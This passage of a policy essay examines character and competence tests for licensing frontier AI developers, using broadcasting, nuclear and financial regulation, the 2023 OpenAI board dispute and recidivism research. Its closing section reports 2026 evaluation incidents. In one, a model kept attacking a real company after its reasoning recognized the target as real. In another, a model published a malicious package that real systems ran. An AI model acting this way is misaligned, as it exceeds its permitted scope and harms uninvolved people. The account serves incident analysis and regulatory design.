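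At Three Mile Island, the NRC had to judge how far a company could recover from dishonesty. After the partial meltdown of Unit 2 in 1979, the NRC kept the undamaged Unit 1 shut while it examined the management. Operators' cheating on licensing exams came to light in 1981. In 1984 the former operating company, Metropolitan Edison, pleaded guilty to one criminal charge over leak tests falsified at Unit 2 before the accident, and did not contest six other charges.

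The NRC nonetheless voted 4 to 1 in 1985 to let Unit 1 restart. It defined the relevant traits as candor, truthfulness, willingness to follow the rules and acceptance of responsibility for safety. It said it would consider the whole pattern of behavior, including corrective action, rather than judge each act in isolation. By then the parent company had set up a new operating subsidiary with different senior managers, and the NRC placed limits on giving people from Unit 2 responsible jobs at Unit 1. A federal appeals court upheld the decision.

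This approach lets a company regain its standing by replacing the people responsible. It is less useful where the person under suspicion controls the company, as Rice did. A company might also dismiss junior staff and call that reform.

### British finance: honesty, integrity and reputation

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) uses the broadest test. Its handbook lists "honesty, integrity and reputation" first among the criteria for deciding whether someone is fit and proper for a senior post. The FCA considers convictions, adverse civil judgments and settlements, but also complaints it finds justified, investigations, criticism by other regulators, and whether the person has ever been dismissed or asked to resign from a position of trust. It also considers whether the person has been candid with regulators in the past, and it can weigh factors the handbook doesn't list.

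The FCA weighs these matters by their seriousness, their relevance to the job, the time that has passed, the person's explanation and any evidence of reform. A candidate must satisfy the regulator, so in practice the candidate carries the burden of proof, but the FCA has to make the case for banning somebody who already works in the industry.

The FCA banned Jes Staley, the former Barclays chief executive, from senior posts because it concluded that he had approved a misleading letter to the regulator. The letter, which Barclays sent in 2019, described his relationship with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. The Upper Tribunal upheld the ban in 2025. In another case, the tribunal doubted that a financial adviser's conviction for a sexual offense was enough by itself to ban him, but it upheld the ban largely because he had also concealed important facts from the FCA.

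| | US broadcasting | US nuclear power | UK finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conduct that counts | Breaches of FCC rules, formal findings of dishonesty, felony convictions | Conduct rationally connected to safe operation | An open list that includes dismissals, complaints and settlements |
| Who has the burden | Applicant at renewal, FCC in a revocation | Applicant for a license, NRC staff in most enforcement cases | Candidate for approval, FCA for a ban |
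| Who hears an appeal | Federal appeal court | Federal appeal court | Upper Tribunal, which can return a refusal for reconsideration but cannot approve the candidate itself |

### A disputed record: Sam Altman and OpenAI's board

No AI company has been through a character hearing, but a hearing on OpenAI would have to examine an accusation made by its former directors. On November 17, 2023, the board removed Sam Altman as chief executive. It said that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had made it harder for the directors to do their job. The announcement gave no examples. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and Altman returned within five days, with a mostly new board.

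The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. OpenAI published a summary of the findings in March 2024, but not the full report. The lawyers reviewed more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people, including the former directors. They concluded that the old board had acted within its discretion after a breakdown of trust, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". They also found that the old board had not removed him over concerns about product safety, the pace of development, the company's finances or its statements to investors.

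That May, Helen Toner, one of the directors who had voted to remove Altman, said he had withheld information, misrepresented events and sometimes lied to the board. She said the directors learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter, did not know that Altman owned OpenAI's startup fund, and several times received inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. OpenAI said Altman had no financial interest in the fund. Altman said he disagreed strongly with Toner's recollection, and the new chair, Bret Taylor, pointed to the outside review.

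In an October 2025 deposition in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder who had voted for Altman's removal, confirmed that he had written a 52-page memo for the independent directors. The memo accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against each other. Sutskever said that much of his material came from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, and admitted that he had not checked some of it with the people concerned. His sworn testimony is good evidence of what he believed, but weaker evidence of events he had only heard about.

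The FCC, the NRC and the FCA would probably each treat this record differently. The FCC's policy would mostly exclude it, because no court or agency has found that Altman deceived the board. The FCA would expect him to disclose the removal and would ask him to explain it. Under the NRC's test, the relevance of each allegation would depend on its subject. Inaccurate statements to directors about safety processes bear directly on how a developer would report to a safety regulator. The ownership of an investment fund is less relevant, although hiding it from the board would still reflect on his candor.

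A regulator could properly treat the board's statement as a reason to investigate. It could ask for the board's minutes, the documents behind the memo, and the full WilmerHale report, although OpenAI might claim that the report is legally privileged. It could then compare what Altman told the directors about safety reviews with the company's records, and let him answer each allegation.

A licensing agency could not infer from Altman's removal that he lied, since the directors held no hearing and gave no particulars. His return does not prove that he was honest. The employees who demanded it may have believed in him, but many also stood to gain from a planned share sale that his removal had put at risk. The outside review deserves more weight than either event, because the lawyers saw documents and questioned people on both sides. But they judged whether his conduct required dismissal, while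 an agency would ask whether his statements are reliable. Conduct that does not require dismissal can still make a person's statements unreliable, and a reader cannot tell from the published summary whether Toner's specific allegations were true. Even proof that an executive had misled his board would not establish that he would mislead a regulator, which would need separate evidence.

One way to handle cases like this is to make the duty to disclose broader than the grounds for refusal. A developer would have to tell the regulator if its board removed a chief executive for lack of candor. The removal would not count against the company unless the regulator established, after a hearing, that the executive had given false information about safety. This would let the regulator examine serious allegations without treating a boardroom dispute as proof of dishonesty.

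### Retaliation and favoritism

The greatest danger in a character test is that officials will use it against people whose views they dislike. "Character" can mean almost anything, and an official who wants to refuse an applicant can usually find something in a long career to object to.

In 1954 New Mexico's bar examiners refused to let Rudolph Schware take the bar exam, citing false names he had used in the 1930s, several arrests that never led to a conviction, and his membership of the Communist Party, which he had left in 1940. In *Schware v. Board of Bar Examiners* (1957) the Supreme Court held that a state may require good character, but only if the standard is rationally connected to fitness for the profession. Schware had explained the false names, arrests alone proved very little, and witnesses had testified to his good conduct over the previous 15 years.

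In a companion case, *Konigsberg v. State Bar of California*, the Supreme Court ruled that California had no adequate evidence of bad character against Raphael Konigsberg, who had refused to answer questions about Communist membership. California again refused to admit him to the bar, this time for obstructing its inquiry, and in 1961 the Court upheld that decision by five votes to four. A duty to answer questions fully can thus become a political test if the regulator is free to choose the questions.

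New York's Department of Financial Services, which now administers the RAISE Act, has itself been accused of applying political pressure. After the 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida, its superintendent, Maria Vullo, urged insurers and banks to reconsider their ties to the National Rifle Association (NRA). According to the NRA, she told executives at Lloyd's of London that she would overlook unrelated violations if they stopped insuring gun groups. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously held that the NRA had plausibly alleged a First Amendment violation, but it did not decide whether the allegations were true. In 2025 an appeals court ruled that Vullo was immune from damages because the law had not clearly prohibited such conduct in 2018.

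Some of the insurance in that case did break New York law, and insurers paid fines for it. An official can therefore use a real violation as leverage. Vullo's department would have the same opportunity with AI developers if the legislature gave it a character test. Copying the "character and general fitness" wording of its virtual-currency rules into the RAISE Act would expand the department's power without limiting its use.

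The FCC's current licensing dispute with ABC shows the problem. In April 2026 the agency ordered eight stations owned by ABC and its parent, Disney, to apply for license renewal, although their licenses did not expire until 2028 to 2031. The FCC said it needed information for an investigation, requested by its chairman, Brendan Carr, in March 2025, into discriminatory employment practices, according to a letter published by the FCC (2026). ABC said the real reason was President Trump's anger at its news coverage and at the comedian Jimmy Kimmel.

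On November 25 a federal judge, Loren AliKhan, blocked the FCC's review of ABC's licenses while the lawsuit continues. She found that ABC was likely to prove retaliation and cited at least 11 occasions on which Trump had publicly urged the FCC to take away the licenses (CBS News, *Judge temporarily blocks FCC from reviewing ABC's licenses*). She held that ABC had shown causation only "at this stage" (quoted in Commander, 2026, *Judge blocks FCC review of ABC licenses as commissioner praises ruling*). FCC Chairman Carr says the agency will appeal and expects to win (TV Technology, *FCC Chairman Carr Remains Defiant Despite Court Striking Down ABC License Review*).

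Early renewal may also have weakened ABC's procedural position, because in a renewal hearing ABC would normally have to prove that it deserved to keep its licenses. In a filing opposing petitions to deny the renewals, the policy group TechFreedom (2026) argued that the FCC cannot end a license early without using the revocation process and its additional safeguards.

Favoritism is harder to challenge than retaliation because it often consists of doing nothing. In 2023 the Media and Democracy Project, a volunteer campaign group, asked the FCC to deny renewal to a Fox station in Philadelphia, arguing that Fox's false claims about voting machines in the 2020 election showed bad character. In January 2025 the FCC's staff rejected that petition and three complaints about election coverage on ABC, CBS and NBC stations. Six days later, after Trump's inauguration, the staff reopened the three complaints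 on their own initiative but left the Fox case closed. The group asked the full commission to review the decision and, after 17 months without an answer, filed its *Petition for a Writ of Mandamus* (2026).

The petition is one party's argument, and the cases differ. The group wanted Fox to lose a license, whereas the other complaints sought a reprimand, an investigation and a fine. The FCC also had good reasons to be wary of denying a license over political coverage. But an agency that cites free speech when it rejects a complaint against one network should explain why it is pursuing complaints against three others.

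A character test can also protect established companies. Under the FCC's policy, a long record of compliance counts in an applicant's favor, which a new company lacks. Founders of new AI companies often come from existing ones, sometimes after bitter disputes, so a former employer could use a reference to hurt a competitor. Rivals can also bring allegations themselves. A rival applicant pressed the bribery charges against RKO, and Musk, whose lawsuit produced Sutskever's testimony, owns a competitor of OpenAI.

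Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, supports licensing but warns that overly complex rules could lock in the dominance of a few companies. A character test could have the same effect through delay, because a new developer may run out of money waiting for approval while an established one keeps selling its models.

### What safeguards can and cannot do

A closed list of relevant conduct would remove much of the discretion that makes retaliation possible. For frontier developers and the executives who hold the posts described earlier, the list could cover:

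- a court's or agency's finding that they made false statements to a government body;
- a conviction for fraud, perjury or another crime of dishonesty;
- a finding that they concealed a safety incident, broke an AI safety law or punished an employee for reporting a danger;
- a finding by the licensing agency, after a hearing, that they gave false safety information to a board, auditor or evaluator;
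- a failure to disclose any of these matters in the application.

The law should also expressly bar regulators from holding certain things against a developer, including political speech, lobbying, criticism of the government and lawful statements by an AI model. A time limit on past misconduct would help too. Under its 1986 policy, the FCC generally ignored misconduct more than ten years old, and an AI law could use a similar period unless the misconduct was part of a continuing pattern.

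Closed lists are hard to maintain. The FCC's lasted about four years before officials decided the public would not accept a policy that ignored murder. In May 2026, a notice from the agency described good character in part as avoiding conduct that "undermines the public trust in the broadcast service", a far looser standard than truthfulness and reliability. An AI agency would face the same pressure after the first scandal its list did not cover. Putting the list in the statute, where only the legislature can change it, would slow its expansion.

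A list that depends on formal findings also favors companies that can afford to settle. In the lawsuit over Fox's election claims, a Delaware court ruled that the statements were false but left a jury to decide whether Fox had known they were. Fox reportedly paid $787 million to settle before trial, so no jury decided that question, which was the one most relevant to its character. A wealthy AI developer could do the same. The licensing agency would then need the power to hold its own hearing on the facts, as the fourth item on the list would allow for safety information, or to require companies to admit the relevant facts when they settle with the government.

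Written reasons make it easier to detect a pretext. In *RKO General*, the court told the FCC to explain how much each violation contributed to its decision and criticized agencies that rely on an overall impression. The court could reject the weak grounds and uphold the strong one only because the FCC had dealt with them separately. An AI agency should also have to explain any departure from its earlier decisions. These requirements would give a refused developer more protection than companies had under the informal federal restrictions of June 2026. But the reasons for a final decision reveal little about why officials chose to investigate one company and not another.

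Courts can correct some abuses, but often slowly and with considerable deference to the regulator. In *Contemporary Media* the judges accepted the FCC's findings of fact because substantial evidence supported them, and they would have overturned its judgments about witnesses only if those were "patently unsupportable". The RKO litigation had lasted more than 15 years when the appeal court ruled. According to TV Technology, ABC sued in August 2026. It won its injunction about three months later, seven months after the FCC ordered the review. Much of the October hearing was about whether ABC could go to court before the FCC had finished. CBS News' *ABC asks federal judge to block FCC's early license review* reports that the government argued ABC had to appeal within the agency first, while ABC said the commission could leave such an appeal undecided indefinitely.

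By then, ABC's lawyers said, the review had already affected the network. They told the court in October that ABC was "making different editorial decisions" in the weeks before the midterm elections (Los Angeles Times, *ABC says it's second-guessing news coverage decisions*, 2026). An AI developer under review might similarly stop criticizing government policy, or change how its model answers political questions, long before a judge heard the case.

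Deadlines would reduce this pressure, but the legislature would have to decide what happens when the agency misses one. Automatic approval would let an unfit developer operate because officials were slow or understaffed. If the application were refused instead, officials could destroy a company by ignoring its application. A developer that already holds a license could continue under its existing conditions until an independent judge ruled, and the government could use a separate emergency power if a model posed an immediate danger. That would limit the harm from a retaliatory review, but it would also let a dishonest company stay in business while it fought the case.

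## Whether past misconduct predicts future misconduct

A regulator that weighs an applicant's past assumes that people who have broken rules are more likely than others to break them again. Researchers have tested this assumption most thoroughly on American lawyers and financial advisers. Applicants' histories were poor predictors of which lawyers would get into trouble, but advisers' records were much better predictors.

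### Lawyers in Connecticut

American states ask would-be lawyers about their convictions, debts, past jobs and mental health. *The Questionable Character of the Bar's Character and Fitness Inquiry* (Levin, Zozula and Siegelman, 2015) tested whether the answers predicted later discipline. The researchers followed lawyers who joined the Connecticut bar between 1989 and 1992. By 2009, the state had disciplined 152 of them, about 2.4%. The researchers found the application files of 145 of these lawyers and compared them with the files of 1,198 randomly chosen lawyers who had never faced discipline.

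*The Folly of Expecting Evil* (Levin, 2014) reports that 5.6% of the disciplined lawyers had disclosed a criminal conviction when they applied to the bar, against 2.1% of the others, and 23.8% had delinquent credit accounts, against 7.2%. After the researchers controlled for other differences, delinquent accounts raised the chance of discipline by about 2.7 percentage points, roughly as much as being male did. A conviction raised it by about 1.1 points, which was not statistically significant.

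An examiner who learned of an applicant's unpaid debts might raise the estimated chance of discipline from 2.4% to 5%, which is still low and hardly a reason to refuse the applicant. The researchers also built a statistical model from the application data to flag everyone with more than a 50% chance of discipline, and it identified two of the 145 people who were disciplined.

That test is demanding, because almost nobody has a better-than-even chance of something that happens to one lawyer in forty. A model can fail it and still separate higher-risk applicants from lower-risk ones. The Connecticut files contained some predictive information, but too little to justify turning anyone away. Levin (2023), in *Rhode Was Right (About Character and Fitness)*, found no evidence that bar examiners had become better at prediction since the 1980s.

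### Financial advisers and brokers

*The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2016) uses the public records of about 1.2 million advisers registered with the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry's self-regulator, at some point between 2005 and 2015. It counts six kinds of disclosure as misconduct, including regulatory penalties, dismissals after allegations, and customer complaints that ended in a settlement or award. About 7.3% of advisers had at least one such disclosure on their record, and 0.6% received a new one in a typical year.

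Advisers with a record of misconduct were about five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. The researchers compared people at the same firm, in the same county and in the same year, so differences between employers or local markets cannot explain the gap. Among current advisers with a record, 27% had two or more disclosures. If misconduct were randomly distributed among advisers, the figure would be about 2%.

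The risk of further misconduct falls with time. In the year after a disclosure, 11% of advisers received another, though some of these may have come from the same dispute. The share fell to about 4% in the fifth year and 1.5% in the ninth, still more than double the average. The FCC generally ignores misconduct more than ten years old, so the evidence it discards is weak.

Advisers were also more than twice as likely to commit misconduct if their firms' executives and officers had misconduct records. This supports vetting the people in charge, but it does not prove that they caused the advisers' misconduct, because firms with bad records tend to hire advisers with bad records.

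Even disputed allegations had some predictive value. Brokers, who appear in the same FINRA database, can ask an arbitrator to expunge (erase) a customer's or employer's allegation. *Deleting misconduct* (Honigsberg and Jacob, 2021) identified 6,660 such requests from 2007 to 2016. Arbitrators granted 84% of the requests they decided on the merits, yet brokers with an expunged allegation were 3.3 times as likely as the average broker to engage in new misconduct. An earlier version of the paper found that refused requests predicted misconduct more strongly than granted ones, so arbitrators had some ability to tell strong allegations from weak ones.

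A character test limited to formal findings would exclude most allegations of this kind. That limit would protect against abuse but make the test somewhat less predictive.

### Why the results differ

The two studies measured different kinds of conduct. Bar examiners looked at applicants' debts, traffic violations and convictions, and the complaints that led to discipline came on average 10.7 years after admission. The adviser study compared misconduct at work with later misconduct in the same line of work, often within a few years.

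Levin describes a study of 235 disciplined doctors that found discipline was strongly associated with unprofessional behavior that supervisors had recorded in medical school. In a separate study, trainee doctors with poor ratings for professionalism or low exam scores had nearly twice the usual risk of later discipline, although most were never disciplined.

Working conditions also affected the lawyers' results. Graduates of lower-ranked law schools more often work alone or in small firms, where a lawyer without office support may miss a deadline or fail to return calls. Some items in the Connecticut files may therefore have predicted where a lawyer would work rather than how honest the lawyer would be.

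The groups had also been screened differently. Connecticut's examiners refused only about 0.14% of applicants, so their decisions removed almost nobody from the study. But law schools may already have rejected or expelled some people with serious records, and others may never have applied. The files were also incomplete, because the state relied mainly on applicants to report their own convictions. No file showed discipline for academic cheating, though 40% to 60% of undergraduates in the late 1980s admitted to cheating.

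The advisers in the study had all passed their licensing exams, and those who reoffended had stayed in the industry long enough to do so. About half of the advisers who committed misconduct lost their jobs, and 44% of those who lost their jobs found new ones in the industry within a year. If the worst offenders were the most likely to leave for good, the study understates how often offenders would have reoffended had they all stayed.

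Closer monitoring can distort the figures in the other direction. Florida admits some lawyers on conditions, mostly because of past addiction or mental illness. Of the 44 it admitted this way in 1998 and 1999, it later disciplined 10, or about 23%, compared with Connecticut's 2.4%. But the bar was monitoring these lawyers, and it punished some of them only for breaking their conditions, for example by missing a drug test. An AI regulator that inspected distrusted companies more often would likewise find more violations there, and could mistake this for proof that it was right to distrust them.

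An AI regulator would learn the most from records of conduct similar to what it wants to predict. For example, a finding that an executive hid test results from an auditor would be much better evidence about future safety filings than an old conviction or a bankruptcy.

### An illustration: what a refusal rule would catch

This example uses invented figures, two of them based loosely on the adviser study. Suppose that 2% of all licensees later commit serious misconduct, that 7% of applicants have a past offense, and that those applicants are five times as likely as other applicants to offend. If *r* is the rate among people with clean records, then 0.07 × 5*r* + 0.93 × *r* = 0.02. So *r* is about 1.6%, and the rate among past offenders is about 7.8%.

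| Out of 10,000 applicants | Number | Later offend | Do not offend |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a past offense | 700 | 55 | 645 |
| With a clean record | 9,300 | 145 | 9,155 |
| Total | 10,000 | 200 | 9,800 |

A regulator that refused all 700 past offenders would prevent about 27% of the misconduct, because people with clean records would commit the rest. It would also turn away roughly 12 harmless applicants for every one who would have reoffended. If past offenders were only twice as likely to offend as people with clean records, the rule would prevent 13% of the misconduct and turn away about 26 harmless applicants for every reoffender. The law professor Alan Dershowitz warned in 1972 that predictions about lawyers would have this problem, because so few lawyers are ever disciplined.

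Records of past misconduct are more useful for deciding whom to watch than for deciding whom to license. Regulators already use brokers' disciplinary histories to choose which brokerage firms to inspect, and an unnecessary inspection harms a firm far less than a refused license. Honigsberg and Jacob cite research by Qureshi and Sokobin in which the 20% of brokers with the highest predicted risk accounted for more than 55% of cases of harm to investors.

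### Companies that break the rules again

A license would normally go to a company, but the evidence on companies is thinner. *Non-Financial Corporate Misconduct and Earnings Restatements*, the most relevant paper, found that companies that had paid regulatory penalties for matters unrelated to their accounts were more likely to restate their earnings (correct figures they had already published) in later years. The link held in comparisons of similar companies. A company that is careless about one set of rules may well be careless about its filings too, although a restatement can also correct an honest mistake.

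The evidence from workplace safety is less clear. Mendeloff, Gray and colleagues identified serious violations of 91 common safety standards at American factories between 1992 and 2002, then checked over ten years whether later inspections found the same standard violated again. Official repeat violations were quite rare, but the researchers' own figures were considerably higher.

Whether past misconduct predicts future misconduct can depend on how a repeat offender is defined. According to Hausfeld's *99 Antitrust Problems, Is Recidivism One*, American antitrust enforcers require both violations to have taken place in the United States, and in practice they look back only ten years. A company that fixed prices in Europe and then in America would not count. An American AI regulator with a similar rule would overlook a developer's false statements to the European Commission.

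*Crime and Punishment* compared companies that pleaded guilty to federal crimes with companies that settled through deferred prosecution, in which prosecutors hold off on a conviction while the company reforms. The companies that settled were more likely to commit regulatory violations later. Leniency may not have caused the violations, because prosecutors choose which companies get these deals, but the finding suggests that a character test should not treat a settlement as a sign of reform.

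### Predicting with a dozen companies

A regulator of frontier AI might license a dozen developers, which is too few to test any prediction. At the rates in the illustration, fewer than one of them on average would have a past offense, and there would be about one serious offender for every four groups of that size. Vetting seven executives at each company would add 84 people, of whom about six would have a record. On average, fewer than one of those six would offend.

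Nobody knows the true rate of serious misconduct among frontier developers. The laws that would define it are new, and no agency has years of cases to count. Even if all twelve companies behaved well throughout a licensing period, that would be statistically consistent with an underlying rate as high as 22%. Unlike FINRA, which oversees hundreds of thousands of brokers, the agency would have too few companies to learn from experience whether its character test worked.

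A company's record also predicts less about its future conduct when its managers leave. OpenAI has had a mostly new board since November 2023, so the previous board's decisions reveal less about what the current one will do. American prosecutors give the most weight to recent criminal cases and to misconduct under the same management, according to anticor.world's *The US publishes a memorandum on corporate liability for corruption*. An AI regulator could do the same and record each finding against the people responsible as well as the company.

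The test would be better timed for AI developers than it is for lawyers. Deborah Rhode, a legal scholar whose 1985 study of bar admission Levin revisits, wrote that character screening comes "both too early and too late", before applicants have faced the pressures of practice and after they have paid for years of training. Leading AI developers have already run safety tests under commercial pressure, so a regulator could examine how they behaved. But they have also spent billions of dollars, which would make refusing them even harder than refusing a law graduate.

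Supporters of a strict test can reply that a frontier developer's misconduct could be far more harmful than a broker's, which would justify acting on weak evidence. The illustration gives this argument some support. With a 7.8% chance of misconduct, refusing a past offender is worthwhile if the misconduct would do more than about 12 times as much harm as refusing a harmless company.

But if the harm would be more than 63 times that cost, the 1.6% risk from companies with clean records is also too high, and the regulator should refuse everyone. The applicant's record would affect the decision only if the harm fell between those two thresholds. For a catastrophe well above both, the better response is to inspect every developer, require strong safeguards from all, and give extra scrutiny to those that have deceived a regulator before.

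### Deterrence

A character test could still be worthwhile if the fear of failing it made companies behave better. Rhode found that bar examiners rejected only about 0.2% of applicants, but she noted that such figures don't measure how many people the test deterred. Some examiners seem to have relied on that uncertainty. In the 1970s a member of a New York character committee said that publishing its rejection figures would "ruin the mystique of the committee", since it hardly ever rejected anyone.

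The expungement study offers better evidence. FINRA's software draws up a random list of possible arbitrators for each case, and some lists have more lenient arbitrators than others, so luck partly determines which brokers get an allegation erased. Honigsberg and Jacob used this randomness to compare brokers whose cases could have gone either way. Brokers who succeeded later had about 0.31 more years with allegations against them than those who failed, counting allegations that arbitrators later erased.

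FINRA punishes repeat offenders more severely, so a broker whose record has been wiped clean has less to fear from the next offense. This weaker deterrence could explain the increase in reported misconduct after erasure. But brokers who got their records erased also stayed in the industry longer, which gave them more time to offend, and much of the increase consisted of further allegations that were also erased, some of which may have been false.

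Deterrence also takes fewer sanctions when most companies obey. Shimshack and Ward (2018) studied enforcement of the Clean Water Act, the main American law on water pollution, and found that an additional sanction deterred ten times as many violations when regulators aimed it at infrequent violators. This was because regulators had to carry out the threat less often against these companies, not because the companies responded more strongly to it.

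By the same logic, a character test could influence developers with clean records even if the agency almost never refused anyone, as long as those developers believed it would. But the test would also give them more reason to hide a first offense.

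## How regulators judge competence

Even a perfect character test would show only that a company tells the truth. An honest developer may still lack the skill to contain a model during testing, to measure what it can do, or to keep thieves away from its weights. Its filings can be sincere and wrong. Regulators in nuclear power and finance therefore examine competence separately from honesty, and they can draw on several kinds of evidence:

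- the qualifications and experience of staff;
- written procedures;
- demonstrations, in which staff perform a task while an examiner watches;
- the applicant's history of incidents;
- reports from outside auditors.

Qualifications and procedures are easy to check, but they show only what a company ought to be able to do. A demonstration shows whether its staff can do it, at least on the day of the test. An incident history covers a longer period, but it will look clean if the company fails to notice its own accidents. An audit is more useful if the auditor inspects systems rather than only reading documents about them.

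### Nuclear power: technical qualifications

The NRC can license a reactor only if it finds the applicant technically qualified to run it. The applicant describes its organization, who is responsible for what, and the qualifications it sets for each job. NRC staff compare this with a published review plan, which draws on industry standards for the education and experience each job requires.

The NRC also requires reactor operators to demonstrate their competence. Each operator needs a personal license, and candidates must pass a written exam and an operating test. Examiners run part of the operating test on a simulator, where they introduce faults and watch how the candidates respond. Licensed operators then take another operating test every year and a written exam every two years. The company must also hold a full emergency exercise with state and local authorities in the two years before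 a new plant receives its first full-power license. It can hire contractors for quality-assurance work, but it remains responsible for that work under NRC rules.

The NRC tightened its training and testing rules after Three Mile Island, where licensed operators misread the state of the reactor and cut back the emergency cooling water. Eighteen months earlier, operators at the Davis-Besse plant had made much the same mistake after the same kind of valve stuck open. An engineer at the company that designed both reactors warned his colleagues in writing, but the warning never reached Three Mile Island's operators. A review of Three Mile Island's own record would not have uncovered the problem, because the earlier incident happened at Davis-Besse.

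### British finance: competence and capability

The FCA's fit-and-proper test lists "competence and capability" as a separate criterion from honesty. The regulator considers whether a candidate has the training its rules require, experience that suits the post, and enough time to do the job. A successful head of trading might therefore fail as a candidate for chief risk officer. The firm must also show that it has adequate resources, including managers with the right skills.

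Approval of this kind does not guarantee good judgment later. The Prudential Regulation Authority fined Carlos Abarca, TSB's chief information officer, whose post had required the regulators' approval. Before the bank moved its customers to the new system, its main supplier, Sabis, confirmed in a letter that it was ready. Much of the letter described what Sabis expected to be able to do rather than what it had already tested. The regulator faulted Abarca for not making sure the bank got better evidence.

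### A fitness test for AI assessors

The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would set a fitness test for the independent verification organizations (IVOs) it would license, but not for AI developers.

The idea resembles an earlier proposal in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025). Under that proposal, developers could opt in to oversight by one of several competing, government-authorized private bodies. In return, they would receive protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of their models. The FRONTIER Act would make assessment compulsory for the largest developers and give the legal protection to the assessors.

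An applicant for an IVO license would submit a plan that covers:

- the benchmarks and methods it would use to judge whether a developer's safeguards are adequate;
- how it would prescribe fixes and check that the developer made them;
- how it would keep its methods up to date as models change;
- any subcontractors it would use;
- the technical qualifications of everyone who would do the work.

Before granting the license, the Under Secretary would have to find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every element of the plan is adequate to ensure that the models the IVO assesses reach "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. Neither finding concerns the applicant's past honesty, although the Under Secretary could add a character test by regulation.

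An IVO would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry, which would be hard because its fees would come from the few developers large enough to need it, and each developer would choose its own IVO. The bill would also shield licensed IVOs from lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they had assessed, unless willful misconduct caused death or serious injury. The main risk to an incompetent IVO would therefore be losing its license.

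The Under Secretary would have to revoke that license on any of six findings. Some of them would work for developers with few changes.

| Finding that would cost an IVO its license | Could a similar rule apply to a developer? |
|---|---|
| Its plan is "materially misleading or inaccurate" | Yes, almost unchanged |
| It departs from its plan in a way that materially impairs its work | Yes, with the developer's safety framework as the plan |
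| A material change compromises its independence from the industry | No, but the regulator could ask whether evaluation staff are independent of the executives who set launch dates |
| Models it verified fall short on risk mitigation, unless it identified the problem, recommended an adequate fix and the developer failed to make it | Only partly, since making the fix is the developer's own job |
| New technology has made its methods obsolete | Yes, with time to update them |
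| It has failed to meet its other duties under the bill | Yes, for serious failures |

Most of the plan would suit developers too. A developer could explain how it tests its models, how it corrects faults, which contractors it relies on and who is qualified to do the work. The adequacy finding would be much harder to apply to developers. An official who certified that every element of a developer's plan was adequate would in effect be vouching for its models, and there is no accepted way to weigh a model's benefits against a small chance of catastrophe.

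Compulsory revocation is also a poor fit. If finding a plan misleading automatically closed a company with hundreds of millions of users, officials would have a strong reason never to make that finding. A regulator that could suspend one activity, such as testing a model's hacking skills, would be more likely to act.

### Audits in Illinois and auditors in California

Illinois's SB 315, which became law in July 2026, is the first American law to require outside audits of large AI developers, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The audit requirement begins in January 2028, a year after most of the law takes effect. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that the delay gives the field time to build the necessary auditing expertise. Large developers must then hire a third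 party every year to audit their compliance with the law's section on frontier AI frameworks (DLA Piper, 2026).

The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates final passage, requires the auditor to have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier-model safety. The auditor and the developer may not hold a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the audit's result. The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for the framework have real authority.

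The FRONTIER Act's audit clause uses much the same words. In both cases the developer decides whether an auditor is competent, and it has little reason to pick the most demanding candidate.

California, by contrast, has set up a register of auditors but does not require frontier developers to hire an auditor. Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1405 in September 2026, along with a bill on how outside verification organizations can assess AI systems for compliance with state law, CIO Dive reported. From January 2029, anyone who wants to sell or carry out an audit of the AI controls that state law requires must first register, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026).

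Auditors will submit their certifications, the standards they apply and the basis for any claim that their methods are accurate. The state will publish this information with a notice that registration is not an endorsement. The law requires each audit team to have the necessary knowledge and skills, but it gives the state no grounds to reject an auditor who files everything, so the state does not test competence in advance. An incompetent auditor could therefore work until somebody complained. If an auditor breaks the rules, the state can remove it after giving notice and a chance to fix the problem.

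California requires an auditor's report to describe what the auditor did not assess and any material gaps in the evidence or access available. This requirement would improve any audit regime, because a regulator could tell an auditor who inspected a system and found no fault from one who never saw it.

### What a review could have found in 2026

In 2026 several developers learned that models they were testing for hacking skills had broken into real companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta traced incidents to a test environment run by the same outside evaluator, Irregular, according to ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of ‘misconfigurations’*. Google later confirmed that it was also affected. The main faults were technical mistakes rather than lies, so these cases are a good test of what a competence review could achieve.

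Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives the fullest account. The company had given its models "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model must break into a machine on a simulated network and retrieve hidden information. It told the models that they had no internet access, but they did, because Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other about the setup.

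The fictional target in one exercise shared its name with a real website. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company behind the site and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. It continued after its reasoning showed it had recognized the system as real. In another exercise, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public registry, and 15 real systems ran it. An unreleased model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

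A reviewer could have asked Anthropic who was responsible for cutting off internet access and how that person had checked. Documents might well have misled the reviewer, since Anthropic's instructions contained the same mistake. If each company had written down which of them controlled the connection, comparing the two versions might have exposed the misunderstanding. But asking an engineer to load an outside web page from one of the affected machines would have revealed it in minutes.

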